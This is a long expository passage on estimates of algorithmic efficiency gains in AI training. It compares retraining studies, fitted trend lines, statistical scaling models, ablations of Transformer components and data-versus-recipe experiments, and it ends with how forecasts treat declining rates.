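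Models differed in how much of their efficiency gain came from needing fewer passes over the training data and how much from using fewer FLOP per pass. ShuffleNet v2, from 2018, needed 4.5 times fewer passes than AlexNet and 5.5 times fewer FLOP per pass, a gain of about 25-fold. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes but only halved the FLOP per pass, a gain of 44-fold. The number of passes matters so much that stopping AlexNet's training early, when it had nearly reached its final accuracy, would have reduced the 44-fold gain to 30-fold.

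The training schedule mattered more. Hernandez and Brown at first lowered the learning rate in sudden steps, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy after exactly 31 passes, just after the first step. Lowering the rate smoothly instead often raised a network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful change in its final accuracy. AlexNet kept its original schedule. Choices like these could easily double or halve the total gain, but over seven years that only changes the yearly factor from 1.7 to about 1.9 or 1.55.

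Even in 2020, the rate of improvement varied more by task than by accuracy target. On ImageNet, efficiency doubled every 17 months at ResNet-50's accuracy, almost the same pace as at AlexNet's lower accuracy. In machine translation, however, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

### Lines through the cheapest models

Outsiders can't afford to retrain large language models, so researchers who study them rely on records of models that companies have already built. They need to know when each model came out, how much training compute it used and how well it scored. The simplest way to turn these records into a rate has four steps:

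1. Choose a capability level, such as a score of 35 on some test.
2. Go through the models that reach it in order of release, and keep each one that used less training compute than all the earlier ones.
3. Plot the logarithm of their training compute against release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly rate.
4. Repeat this for other capability levels and average the slopes.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability level fell, using models released between 2023 and 2025. He took most of his compute figures from Epoch AI's database and his scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At level 35 on the index, five models in turn set a record for low compute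 between January and September 2025, and a line fitted to them shows the compute needed falling 26-fold a year. Across the twelve levels with enough models to fit a line, the median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold.

Some of these fitted rates are hard to believe. At level 45, the rate is about 30,000-fold a year. The first model to reach that level was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. Training did not become ten times more efficient in that week, so xAI had probably used far more compute than it needed. Leaving out level 45 lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

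Errors in the compute figures also tend to raise the estimated rate. The method keeps only the models that used the least compute, so a model whose figure is much too low becomes part of the trend line, while one whose figure is much too high usually drops out. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year, before he found mistakes in the figures for a couple of models.

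Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the results depended mainly on two models that used a great deal of compute, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. Shah withdrew the objection but still thought that a method with such scattered results was unreliable.

Their forecasts were nevertheless close. Each predicted how much less compute a model would need by 29 September 2026 to roughly match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released exactly a year earlier. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction and Shah about 13-fold. Shah agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for this kind of progress, but he expected the forecast to overstate the true gain, partly because companies increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks.

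### Statistical models

The other method uses all the models instead of only the cheapest, but it requires an assumption about how compute, capability and time are related. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu applied it to image classifiers in 2022, and Ho and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2024. They began with a scaling law, an equation that relates a language model's error to its size and training data:

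L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain at any scale. The other letters are constants. To represent better algorithms, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. In the equation, a language model from 2023 therefore behaves like a larger one from 2012 trained on more text.

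They fitted about 90 versions of this equation to 231 language models and chose the one that best predicted results they had held back. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective size and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If better methods doubled effective size every 17 months and effective data every 17 months, they would double effective compute every 8.5 months. The actual estimate was 8.4 months, or a factor of 2.7 per year.

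According to Tadepalli, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute required for image classifiers halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That is considerably faster than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found for the same kind of task, although 16 months is well inside the interval. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes about 45% of the progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

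Newer language models compete on benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model should score about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then assumed that

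C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they looked at families of models that a company had trained with the same recipe at different sizes, since differences within a family should come from compute alone. With k known, they could calculate b for each leading model and see how fast it rose. It rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

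The result depends heavily on k, and only three model families had enough data to estimate it, all made by Meta and each with four models. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a yearly gain of about 20-fold. The gain is larger when k is low because extra compute then adds little capability, so more of the observed improvement is attributed to algorithms and data. The same researchers also fitted lines through the models that took the least compute to train, which gave a median gain of about 10-fold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 400-fold.

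### The estimates side by side

Some widely quoted figures are judgements rather than measurements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4-fold a year. Anson Ho, the first author of both language model papers, judged it to be 10-fold in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. His figure includes post-training, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions or reasons through problems.

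Two papers from later in 2026 rely on older estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold. Tadepalli's estimate of 2.5-fold is based on four figures, none of them from the 2025 benchmark study or from Scher's analysis, which explains much of the gap between his figure and Ho's.

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Yearly factor | Interval |
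|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Retraining to a fixed accuracy | 1.7 | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image classifiers, up to 2022 | Statistical model | 2.5 | 1.4–8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Amodei, 2025 | Language models in 2025 | Informal guess | 4 | not given |
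| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, up to 2025 | Statistical model | 6 | 1–50 (across families) |
| Scher, 2025 | Language models, 2023–2025 | Lines through the cheapest models | 16 or 57, overall judgement 20 | 2–200 (80%, for the judgement) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Language models, all training | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
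| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running models | Pooled earlier estimates | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

Even these wide intervals may be too narrow. When Ho recalculated the interval for the 2024 study with updated data, it grew to between 1.5 and 64.

### Why the estimates disagree

The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that this can bias the estimate of algorithmic progress in either direction. If the companies with the best methods each year also use the most compute, the equation attributes some of the benefit of their methods to compute, which makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was. If companies with little compute make up for it with better methods, progress looks faster than it was.

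Ho accepts the criticism. In his essay for Epoch AI, he calls it potentially devastating and writes that the true growth rate might be as little as one-ninth of his paper's estimate. If he means the exponential rate, efficiency would have grown by about 12% a year instead of 170%.

Developers seem to differ a great deal in efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that technology specific to one developer can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61, while the improvements shared by all developers amounted to a factor of 7.5 over the whole period studied. Including a few more models from an efficient or inefficient company could therefore noticeably change the estimated trend.

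The studies also count different improvements. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text after pre-training, the main phase in which they learn from large amounts of text. Later studies used benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training. Companies publish little about how much compute post-training takes, so Scher mostly counted only pre-training compute. He guessed that post-training added less than 10% for the vast majority of his models. Because this method includes the gains from post-training but mostly leaves out its compute, the later rates should be higher even if pre-training improved at the same pace throughout.

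Benchmark scores can exaggerate progress too. A model trained on material that resembles the tests can match an older model's score without being as useful in other work. Ho thinks this justifies only a small reduction in estimated progress, because models trained this way still improve somewhat on other tasks.

A model that takes less compute to train can be more expensive to run. As a check on his results, Scher compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of roughly 40-fold a year. But it wrote much longer chains of reasoning before answering, which made it more expensive to use.

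### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Scher measured catch-up progress, and followers have advantages that the first developer lacked. They know the result is possible, they may know how the leader achieved it, and they can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed to learn from.

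Scher argues that estimates of catch-up progress should include distilled models, because developers will normally have older models to distill. This makes sense for estimating how soon a smaller company could match today's best model. It is less helpful for predicting how far a leading company could get with a fixed amount of compute, since that company has no better model to distill. For a similar reason, the 2025 study excluded models known to be distilled, although including them changed its results little.

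Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on what old methods would have achieved with today's compute, and hardly anyone trains a huge model with outdated methods. It can be estimated indirectly with the equation in the 2025 study. On that equation's scale, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms and data would have produced about 0.3 units of that with no increase in compute. Because k is uncertain, the 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

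Finished models have also become more efficient to run. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to classify an image at AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold in five years, close to the rate they found for training. For language models, Gundlach and others found that the price of achieving a given benchmark result fell 5- to 10-fold a year. When they compared only openly available models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the fall was about 3-fold a year.

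That number is close to the 2024 estimate for pre-training but does not independently confirm it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, which lets small models acquire the abilities of ever better large ones. The gains behind the 2024 estimate, which is based on predicting text, have other causes.

### Amodei's figure and the charge of double counting

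Amodei based his guess on what he called compute multipliers, improvements that let a company reach the same result for less money. He wrote that companies regularly find small ones of about 1.2-fold, sometimes medium ones of about 2-fold, and occasionally one of about 10-fold. He started from Hernandez and Brown's rate of 1.68-fold a year, but thought progress had probably sped up since, and noted that their rate left out hardware and how efficiently programs use it.

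Byrnes suspects that Amodei's industry estimate of a 4-fold gain per year counts some gains twice. At that pace, efficiency would have grown 16,000-fold in seven years. Byrnes thinks that even a generous reading of Amodei's remarks implies at least 3,000-fold, which he finds absurd. He credits better learning algorithms with less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, excluding the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data.

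He suspects that much of the rest is hardware work counted as algorithmic progress. Suppose a new chip does low-precision arithmetic faster, and engineers adapt the training method to use this and cut costs by a factor of 1.3. Amodei might count this as an algorithmic gain, although measures of chip performance already include it.

Data on chip utilization give this some support. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collected figures for several large training runs. These runs used 30% of the hardware's peak speed in 2019, 46% in 2022, 38% to 55% in 2024, and 39% in 2025. Utilization has not risen steadily, so if Amodei's multipliers include the work of maintaining it, they overstate the net gain.

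Other readers pointed out that Amodei had given a rate for 2025, not for the whole seven years. Byrnes accepted this, but doubted that progress could have sped up much, because he expected the easiest improvements to have come first. Another reader had assumed that compute multipliers included better data, which would make a 4-fold gain per year much less surprising. Amodei did not break down the figure in his remarks, so the charge of double counting is plausible but unproven.

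Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy estimated that nanochat cost about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 100 is equivalent to about 1.9-fold a year, and he attributes the largest part of it to better data. A similar comparison by Epoch AI, between GPT-3 and a 2025 model trained with about the same compute, suggests 2- to 5-fold a year.

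### Whether the pace has changed

Between 2020 and 2025, the main measured estimates of yearly efficiency gains rose from 1.7-fold to 2.5, 2.7, 6 and then at least 16. The rise may partly reflect changes in what researchers measured, as they moved from images to language, from text prediction to benchmarks, and from pre-training alone to a mixture that includes post-training. Only a comparison within a single study can show whether progress sped up or the estimates rose because the methods changed.

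The AlexNet record shows a 4.3-fold gain by 2014 and a 44-fold gain by 2019. That is about 2.1-fold a year until 2014 and 1.6-fold a year afterwards, but the early figure rests on one network, GoogLeNet. When Scher limited his analysis to models released since July 2024, the median rate was nearly unchanged at about 17-fold a year, while the weighted average rose from 57-fold to about 70-fold. Neither record is long or detailed enough to reveal a moderate change in the rate of improvement.

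The best evidence of acceleration comes from the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the capability of the leading models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But capability also depends on compute, so it could have risen faster without any change in efficiency. On artificial data with a constant trend, their test also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

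A single large improvement can also make a trend look faster than it is. Ho writes in an essay for Epoch AI that early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, brought roughly a 10-fold efficiency gain on some benchmarks. If efficiency otherwise tripled each year, it would grow 90-fold (3 × 3 × 10) over two years that included this gain, an average of about 9.5-fold a year. That is almost exactly Ho's current estimate, but a forecaster who extrapolated that rate would be assuming another invention as important as reasoning models every two years.

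Progress may have sped up since 2024, but the evidence is weak. These figures show no slowdown like the one in compilers. A reasonable starting point for predicting how soon other developers will match an existing model is that training efficiency will improve 10- to 20-fold a year over the next year or so. A rate of 3- to 6-fold a year is better supported for what a leading company gains when its compute stays fixed, though the true figure could easily lie outside that range. The estimates above 10-fold rest on only two or three years of data, which is far too little to extrapolate over a decade.

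## Whether the measured AI gains can be repeated

An efficiency trend is safer to extrapolate if it comes from a steady series of inventions, as in Bixby's solvers, than if it comes from one or two jumps, as in most textbook algorithms. The average yearly rate can be the same in both cases, so researchers have tried to break the total AI gain into parts by retraining small models with older components, designs or data.

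### The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule

Until about 2017, most leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on all earlier ones. It can also process all the tokens in a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

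A second large change concerned how to divide training compute between model size and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that, for ten times the compute, their rule was to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens.

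*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reached a different answer from experiments on more than 400 models. It recommended increasing model size and training data equally, so ten times the compute should mean about 3.2 times as much of each. The paper tested this with Chinchilla, a model trained with the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion but was trained on four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher and GPT-3 had used only one or two.

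The Chinchilla rule corrected a mistake that developers can't correct again. They can't repeat the switch from LSTMs to Transformers either, although another new design might bring a similar jump. If these two changes produced most of the measured gain, its past rate is weak evidence for its rate over the next decade.

### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much other improvements to language models had contributed. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest efficiency gain, 87%, came from normalizing the network's signals (keeping them at a steady size) before each block instead of after it. A newer way of representing word order improved efficiency by 44%, a newer activation function (the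 formula each unit applies to its input) by 17%, and newer learning-rate schedules by less than 5%.

These gains do not multiply as forecasters usually assume. When Gundlach and colleagues swapped four components at once, they measured a 1.33-fold difference in efficiency, but multiplying the components' separate gains had predicted 3.55-fold. For the whole change from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, they measured 7.9-fold, compared with a predicted 21.7-fold. They compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

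The size of the shortfall is uncertain because it depends on how the gains are measured. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to many training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual runs instead, the four components together gave a 2.7-fold gain, much closer to the prediction, and the whole change from the LSTM gave a 5.9-fold gain.

They also took rough figures from published work for improvements they had not tested. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These bring the total gain to 76-fold. The 2024 estimate by Ho and others implies a 22,000-fold gain over about the same period, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

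### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained each design at a range of sizes. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. For each design they fitted the equation

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, 1.9 is the loss they assume would remain at any scale, and A and a are constants. The exponent a measures how quickly more compute reduces the rest of the loss. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with older components and 0.093 for the modern one.

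A small difference in exponents has a large effect over many orders of magnitude of compute. If the older Transformer gets ten times more compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.089/0.067), or about 21 times more, to match the improvement. The Transformer's advantage therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in its compute. The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, which suggests that the newer components help by about the same factor at any scale.

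The gain from the Chinchilla rule also depends on scale. A formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive from the two rules gives a gain of only about 1.2-fold for a training run of 10^20 FLOP, but about 7-fold at 10^23. This may be why the mistake lasted two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that it made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

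Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute budget they use for 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, which commentators still quote. The current total, equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year since 2012, is smaller than the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues say that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the difference.

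### How far the extrapolation runs

The 352-fold figure is a projection rather than a measurement. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on at most 40 tokens per parameter, which takes roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The experiments cover about two and a half orders of magnitude of compute, and the projection extends nearly five orders beyond that. Checking the figure directly would require training an LSTM with at least 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has a commercial reason to do.

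Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total efficiency gain depends on the gap between the exponents. When they held the result measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed and made the gap 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the exponent without holding that result fixed, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, though this also changed the predictions at scales where they had measurements. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case.

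The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They did test a two-layer LSTM, but it performed worse at every size. Other researchers had found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech recognition, which supports the direction of the result more than its magnitude.

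*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a larger model of 165 million parameters. Together, three improvements that work at any scale raised its efficiency about 3.5-fold. Josephson compares this with the 10- to 50-fold gains that other researchers report for the Transformer at large scale. He did not test the improvements at several model sizes, so this is weaker evidence about scale than the fitted curves.

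### The choice of reference algorithm

If a gain grows with compute, measured efficiency can rise every year even if no one invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with modern mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with exponentially more compute each year. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but against dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, it is twice as high in both the first year and the last, so its growth rate is zero.

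Suppose the first model in the series is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM. Five years later, the advantage has grown to about 11,500-fold, although the developers still use the same method. The increase comes entirely from spending more on compute, so a lab that kept its training runs at the original size would have gained nothing.

A forecaster can still use the LSTM as a reference while compute keeps growing, because larger models have a larger advantage over it. But the forecast will be wrong if compute growth slows and the forecaster still assumes that efficiency will rise by 63% a year. Whitfill and colleagues also concluded that slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress. In their model, this happens because labs can run fewer experiments. Slower compute growth would also mean that each existing method gains less from scale, and both effects could occur at once.

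Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect using an earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for models that grew with the largest training runs, and about every 13 months for models that stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The 13-month figure includes the one-time switch to Transformers, and without that switch, progress at fixed compute would have been much slower. Forethought suggests elsewhere that the returns to research effort, r, might be half as large if training compute stopped growing. That would bring most of the central estimates of r for AI below 1.

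The published trend estimates do not account for the possibility that efficiency improves at different rates at different amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 benchmark study that it may improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test this and assumed a single rate.

### Progress since the two large changes

Efficiency kept improving rapidly after 2022, so the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule cannot explain all the gains. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, after the Chinchilla rule was public and long after leading developers had adopted Transformers. The improvements that all developers shared raised efficiency 7.5-fold in less than two years, or three- to fourfold a year.

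Those improvements helped small models much more than the best ones, whose progress came mainly from larger training runs. The training compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, and compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Efficiency mattered a great deal for catching up, as the compute needed to reach a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold among major developers.

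The NanoGPT speedrun is further evidence that progress did not stop. Its contestants cut training time 31-fold between 2024 and 2026, almost entirely by reducing the number of operations, although the model, the text and the target loss all stayed small. This exceeds the 7.9-fold gain Gundlach and colleagues measured between the LSTM and the modern Transformer. Contestants tuned their methods for one task, so some of the speedup would probably disappear elsewhere. Even so, it is hard to argue that small models have little left to gain.

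Mixture-of-experts may be a third large change whose benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a constant 2-fold gain from it, but Forethought cites two later studies that found larger gains. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10^20, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. The studies disagree too much to give a reliable figure, but if either is roughly right, developers have made another large improvement to the Transformer since its invention.

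DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, used mixture-of-experts, lower-precision arithmetic and a more compact way of storing earlier text. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. The comparison overstates the algorithmic gain, because Llama 3.1-405B used an unusually large amount of compute and the gain from lower-precision arithmetic comes partly from better use of hardware. But it does show that developers were still finding substantial savings more than two years after Chinchilla.

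### How much came from better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that data explains most of the recent gains. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has practically the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, which may partly reflect greater familiarity with the kind of reasoning the tests require.

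Someone who shared the essay on an online forum at first thought that Gundlach and colleagues' results supported it. One of the paper's co-authors replied that they had not attributed the unexplained part of the measured gain to data. Their experiments measured how well models predict a fixed collection of text, and better training data may improve a model's answers to exam questions without making it much better at predicting that text. The person who shared the essay accepted the correction, but Millidge's argument doesn't depend on the paper.

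Millidge also proposed training an old and a new model design on both old and new data with the same compute, and said he would bet on the data making the larger difference. An experiment published in September 2026 did almost exactly this. It used one publicly available training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, which covered the network design, optimizer and training settings, ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. The experimenters trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

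At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data raised efficiency 12-fold, while improvements in recipes over the same length of time raised it 3.7-fold. Data contributed about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Millidge would have won his bet, at least for small models and these benchmarks.

Together, the newest recipe and dataset improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold in six years. A forecaster who multiplied their separate gains would get 44-fold (12 × 3.7), overstating the total by a factor of three. The experimenters nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

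The measured value of a dataset also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmark questions mostly test ordinary English prose. The experiment may also understate the gains from better recipes, since many of them mainly keep very large training runs from failing, which saves little compute in a small run.

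Byrnes divides nanochat's 600-fold cost advantage over GPT-2 similarly, though by guesswork. Besides the factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, he suggests 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimizations (which he expects to reach a ceiling) and 8 for better data. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat was trained on far more carefully selected educational material. Because both models were scored on tests of knowledge and reasoning, Byrnes would be shocked if the data had not mattered a great deal. But he chose the factors to fit a known total, so the split illustrates his view and is not evidence for it.

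### Whether data can keep improving

Better data may help small models more than large ones, the opposite of the pattern for Transformers. A small model can store only so much, so it helps to remove poor material first. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested this with a sample of about 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text.

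The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough compute, provided that the model had at least 330 million parameters and went through the text many times. Large models could even learn something from extra documents whose words Mohri and colleagues had shuffled randomly. A shuffled page that contains "France" and "Paris" is still evidence that the two are connected.

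*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that, for models that learn from images and captions, filtering the data helps less as training compute grows. A strict filter leaves so little data that a large training run has to repeat it many times, and each repetition teaches the model less.

Mohri and colleagues predict that leaving a 240-trillion-token web collection unfiltered could become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP. They extrapolate far beyond their experiments, which used samples of at most 10 billion tokens. The largest training runs now use roughly 10^26 FLOP, so filtering should remain useful for some time. But the 12-fold gain from data at 10^19 FLOP may be considerably smaller for the leading models, at least the part that came from stricter filtering.

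Filtering is also limited because it can only select the best of what people have already written. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls the best data obtainable from human experts and their work the "human-quality ceiling". AI companies have been moving towards it. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and companies that once hired large crowds to label data now recruit specialists. To get past this ceiling, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any person has, which takes more compute and more thought.

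Forethought expects data problems to slow progress once rather than stop it. An AI system can practise on problems whose answers a program can check, even if no person could have written the solution. It can also think about a question for a long time and then train a new model to give the same answer quickly. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

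Forethought adds the caveat that data in many areas has been getting closer to the human ceiling for years. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the ceiling may matter less than it seems. Forethought believes that a shortage of high-quality web text held back progress in 2025, but that new training techniques made up for it. Developers may therefore keep improving their data, though probably by making it rather than finding it. The gains since 2019 are a poor guide to how fast data will improve this way, because the datasets in the September 2026 experiment were mostly selected from the same web pages.

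### Post-training and reasoning

The experiments on components and datasets leave out reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and may be the largest recent improvement. These models learn through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt a task many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Gundlach and colleagues exclude the resulting gain of roughly 10-fold from their study. They note that reasoning models cost substantially more to run, so developers who count only training compute overstate the saving.

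The gain from reinforcement learning probably also depends on scale. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each problem. If it succeeds 5% of the time, it produces about five good solutions per problem to learn from. If it succeeds 0.01% of the time, it solves only about one problem in a hundred and learns nothing from most of the compute. According to Forethought, several studies found that the benefits level off much earlier in small models than in large ones, but nobody has measured how the gain grows with compute the way Gundlach and colleagues did for Transformers.

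If so, reasoning could not have produced its 10-fold gain in 2018, when no model was good enough to benefit. Other methods that look useless today may become worthwhile with larger training runs. A lab that tests a new idea only on small models could easily reject it, since even the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is modest at 10^15 FLOP. Continued growth in compute would then both increase the value of old methods and help researchers find new ones.

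Forethought concludes that scale-dependent gains could justify a lower forecast for progress at fixed compute, because past progress was slower than it appeared, or a higher one, because the methods available at 10^27 FLOP may differ greatly from those available at 10^20. The only measurements supporting the lower forecast come from small models, and the higher forecast depends on methods that nobody has found yet. The Transformer, the Chinchilla rule and reasoning models arrived within about seven years of each other, which makes another large improvement plausible, but this record is far too short to predict when it will come.

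## How AI forecasts have treated future efficiency gains

AI forecasters can't predict when the next large improvement will come, but they still have to assume some rate of efficiency growth. Some published models keep the rate constant, some let it decline or end growth once efficiency reaches a cap, and some make it depend on research inputs. This choice can affect a forecast more than the measured starting rate does.

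### Constant and declining rates compared

Suppose efficiency triples in the first year. If it keeps tripling, four years of progress multiply it by 3⁴, or 81. But suppose each year's gain, measured in logarithms, is half the previous year's. The yearly factors are then 3, 1.73, 1.32 and 1.15, and the four-year total is

3^(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 3^1.875 ≈ 8

The sum in the exponent stays below 2 no matter how many terms it has, so the total gain stays below 3², or 9. If the first year instead brings a tenfold gain, four years at a constant rate give a total gain of 10,000. Under the halving rule, four years give about 75, and the total stays below 100 however many years follow.

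If the logarithmic gain shrinks by only 10% a year instead of halving, the exponents can add up to as much as 10, which leaves much more room for growth.

| How the yearly gain changes | Four years, starting at 3-fold | Four years, starting at 10-fold | Upper limit (3-fold / 10-fold start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 81 | 10,000 | none |
| Logarithmic gain falls 10% a year | 44 | about 2,700 | 59,000 / 10 billion |
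| Logarithmic gain halves each year | 8 | 75 | 9 / 100 |

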